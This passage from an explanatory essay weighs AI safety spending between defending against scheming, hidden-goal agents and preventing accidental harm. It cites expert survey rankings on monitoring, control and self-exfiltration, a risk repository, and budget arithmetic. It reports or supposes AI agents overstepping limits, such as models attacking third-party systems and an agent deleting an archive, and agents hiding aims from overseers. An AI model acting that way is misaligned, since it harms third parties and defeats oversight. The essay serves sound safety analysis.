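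That conclusion is right but incomplete, because the same numbers also support Wentworth's view of which problem should come first. The chance of surviving both stages starts at 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%. If each billion dollars doubles the odds of surviving the stage it is spent on, spending the first billion on early systems raises this chance to about 0.95%, while spending it on superintelligence raises it to about 1.78%. Under these assumptions, the next billion should always go to the stage with the higher risk, which would be superintelligence until it had received nearly $10 billion.

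However, the commenter assumed that both problems are equally easy to make progress on. If nobody knows how to make progress on aligning superintelligence, a billion dollars might barely change those odds, and control could be the better investment. A third commenter said that control might be five or ten times less important than preventing slop and still be necessary. If an AI's research must be both honest and correct, both problems have to be solved.

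Another objection is that some of Wentworth's scenarios are failures of management. A company might never ask for the safety research, or might ignore it, and no technical project can stop a company from being reckless. Wentworth replies that technical understanding still helps, because companies and regulators find it much easier to act sensibly when they have reliable knowledge, as they do in a mature field such as electrical engineering.

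Wentworth's argument reveals a gap in dividing safety work into security and accident prevention, though it does not show that control is unimportant. Most measures that stop an agent from deleting an archive do not help detect errors in its research. A developer that plans to rely on research done by AI needs separate ways to check it, such as breaking a problem into parts that people or programs can verify.

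### What experts and risk frameworks emphasise

The best recent evidence on priorities comes from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), in which 53 experts rated areas of technical work on AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose areas they knew well from a list of 105 and scored each from 1 to 5 for importance (how far solving it would reduce severe harm) and for tractability (how much progress an extra $10 million could buy over two years). O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings by multiplying the two average scores.

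The table lists some areas relevant to opposition and indifference. The second column roughly classifies each area by the failure it mainly addresses. Some of the security work also protects against human attackers.

| Area | Mainly addresses | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | Opposition | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
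| Oversight and monitoring of agents | Both | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | Opposition | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | Both | 23 | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Robustness to underspecification | Indifference | 26 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 6 |
| Uncertainty quantification | Indifference | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Access control and interface hardening | Both | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
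| Preventing models from copying themselves out | Opposition | 58 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

These results lean towards defending against opposition, but the evidence is weak. Only four people rated the importance of evaluating deception and scheming. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have fallen from third place to a tie for eighth. About one in ten of the invited experts took part. Most of those invited had written important papers in the areas on the list, and they may have been generous in rating subjects they had built careers on.

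The ranking also depends on the definition of importance, which counts only harms that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. Destroying one firm's customer records would not qualify. None of the 105 area titles mentions side effects or reward hacking, although some broader areas may cover them. An expert who thought these problems deserved the most attention could not easily have expressed that in a rating.

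Experts' support for monitoring agents may be the most reliable finding. This area received more ratings than most, and O'Brien and colleagues list it among the five on which experts agreed most. Robustness to underspecification, roughly the ability to cope with goals or instructions that leave something out, is among the ten areas on which they disagreed most.

Access control tied for the third-highest importance score but ranked only 44th. Experts doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for such security work. The low rank does not mean that a company should neglect permissions, because the question was about research that needs new money, and a company can often restrict an agent's account with tools it already has.

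*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classified 1,480 of them by cause. Of these, the frameworks presented 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and left the rest unclear. They attributed 42% to AI systems' decisions or actions and 38% to people's.

The even split does not show that opposition and indifference receive equal attention. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This includes a person using AI to commit fraud, but it could also include an indifferent agent that knowingly destroys an archive to free disk space. Their database also does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a minor risk that appears in twenty frameworks counts twenty times as much as a catastrophic one that appears once.

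The survey records what experts think would be valuable, and the repository records what authors mention. Neither measures how much money or how many researchers each problem receives, so an area could rank highly in both and still have almost no funding.

### What the disagreement depends on

The disagreement is partly about how likely opposition is. Investigators have not found an agent pursuing a lasting hidden goal, and people who expect that to continue will put more money into reliability. Those who think more capable systems will hide their aims have a reason to prepare early, because there may be no near misses first.

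Severity can matter more than likelihood. In the two-site example, the opponent and the indifferent agent can do the same amount of damage, and the company should split its budget if the chance of an opponent is above 37.5%. If an opponent would do ten times as much damage at each site, and each unit of budget also prevented ten times as much of it, the threshold would fall to about 6%. With a factor of a hundred for both, it would fall to about 0.6%. Two people who agree that the chance of an opponent is 5% could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one expects lost records and the other a global catastrophe.

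Accidents can also be extremely severe, so opposition should not automatically get the higher severity estimate. An agent running a power grid could cause a disaster without intending to. But an opponent can choose the moment when the damage would be greatest and interfere with the response, while an accident would do either only by chance. It seems reasonable to expect worse outcomes from an opponent with the same access and abilities, though nobody has measured how much worse.

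The division also depends on whether businesses will pay for reliability without outside funding. Customers notice when an agent fails, and a developer whose agents delete databases should lose sales. If this pressure is strong enough, charities and governments can do more good by funding work on concealed opposition, which customers cannot see until it is too late. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may have an incentive to understate what their models can do to meet regulatory standards. That would give them a reason to underinvest in finding hidden abilities.

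The commercial argument works only for failures that customers notice and care about. Anthropic's models attacked systems belonging to people who weren't using those models, so those people's losses would not show up as lost sales. A customer may also prefer an agent that keeps trying, just as Anthropic's employees found Mythos 5 more usable without its exercises in accepting failure. Businesses may therefore pay for agents that finish more tasks but not pay enough for ones that stop when they should.

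Slow progress on reliability compared with accuracy might mean that companies have spent too little on reliability, or only that it is a harder problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* calls for the US government to support research on reliability as well as security. It cites polling in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI, and argues that low trust will slow the adoption of useful systems. That gives developers a commercial reason to make their systems more reliable, but a developer that raises public trust in AI generally shares the benefit with its competitors. This is a good reason for some public funding of reliability research, especially where every developer can use the results.

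The choice is easier if one measure can reduce both kinds of harm. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo makes a similar argument about misuse by people and misalignment in AI systems. A company needs much of the same infrastructure to monitor its users and its models, and finding an AI that will suddenly change its behaviour resembles finding a backdoor planted by a person. Ngo suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment for many purposes. Accidents differ more from opposition than misuse does, because no adversary is searching for gaps, but some defences still work against both.

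In the earlier example, a company has to protect ten sites with 4 units of budget. Spreading the money evenly reduces the loss at each site by only 0.4. If the same money could buy one measure that reduces the loss by 3 at every site, such as a limit on how many records any account can delete in a day, the company would lose 7 whether the agent was indifferent or an opponent. Concentrating the budget on the busiest site would be better only if the chance of an opponent were below about 6%.

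*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives another reason to look for measures like this. Cryptographers assume that somebody is reading every message, even though this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption will also work in easier cases. The post adds that worst-case thinking can help even without an opponent, when many separate things could go wrong. If there are 100 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, so it may be worth eliminating problems that each sound far-fetched.

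A measure that works in the hardest case can be too burdensome in the easy ones. Requiring two engineers to approve every command would restrain both maintenance agents but make either nearly useless. The server company should probably start with permissions, isolation and backups the agent cannot reach, because they take modest effort and protect the records whichever agent it has. After that, the two kinds of work compete more directly, because an engineer who spends a week measuring failures on ordinary jobs cannot spend that week attacking the monitor.
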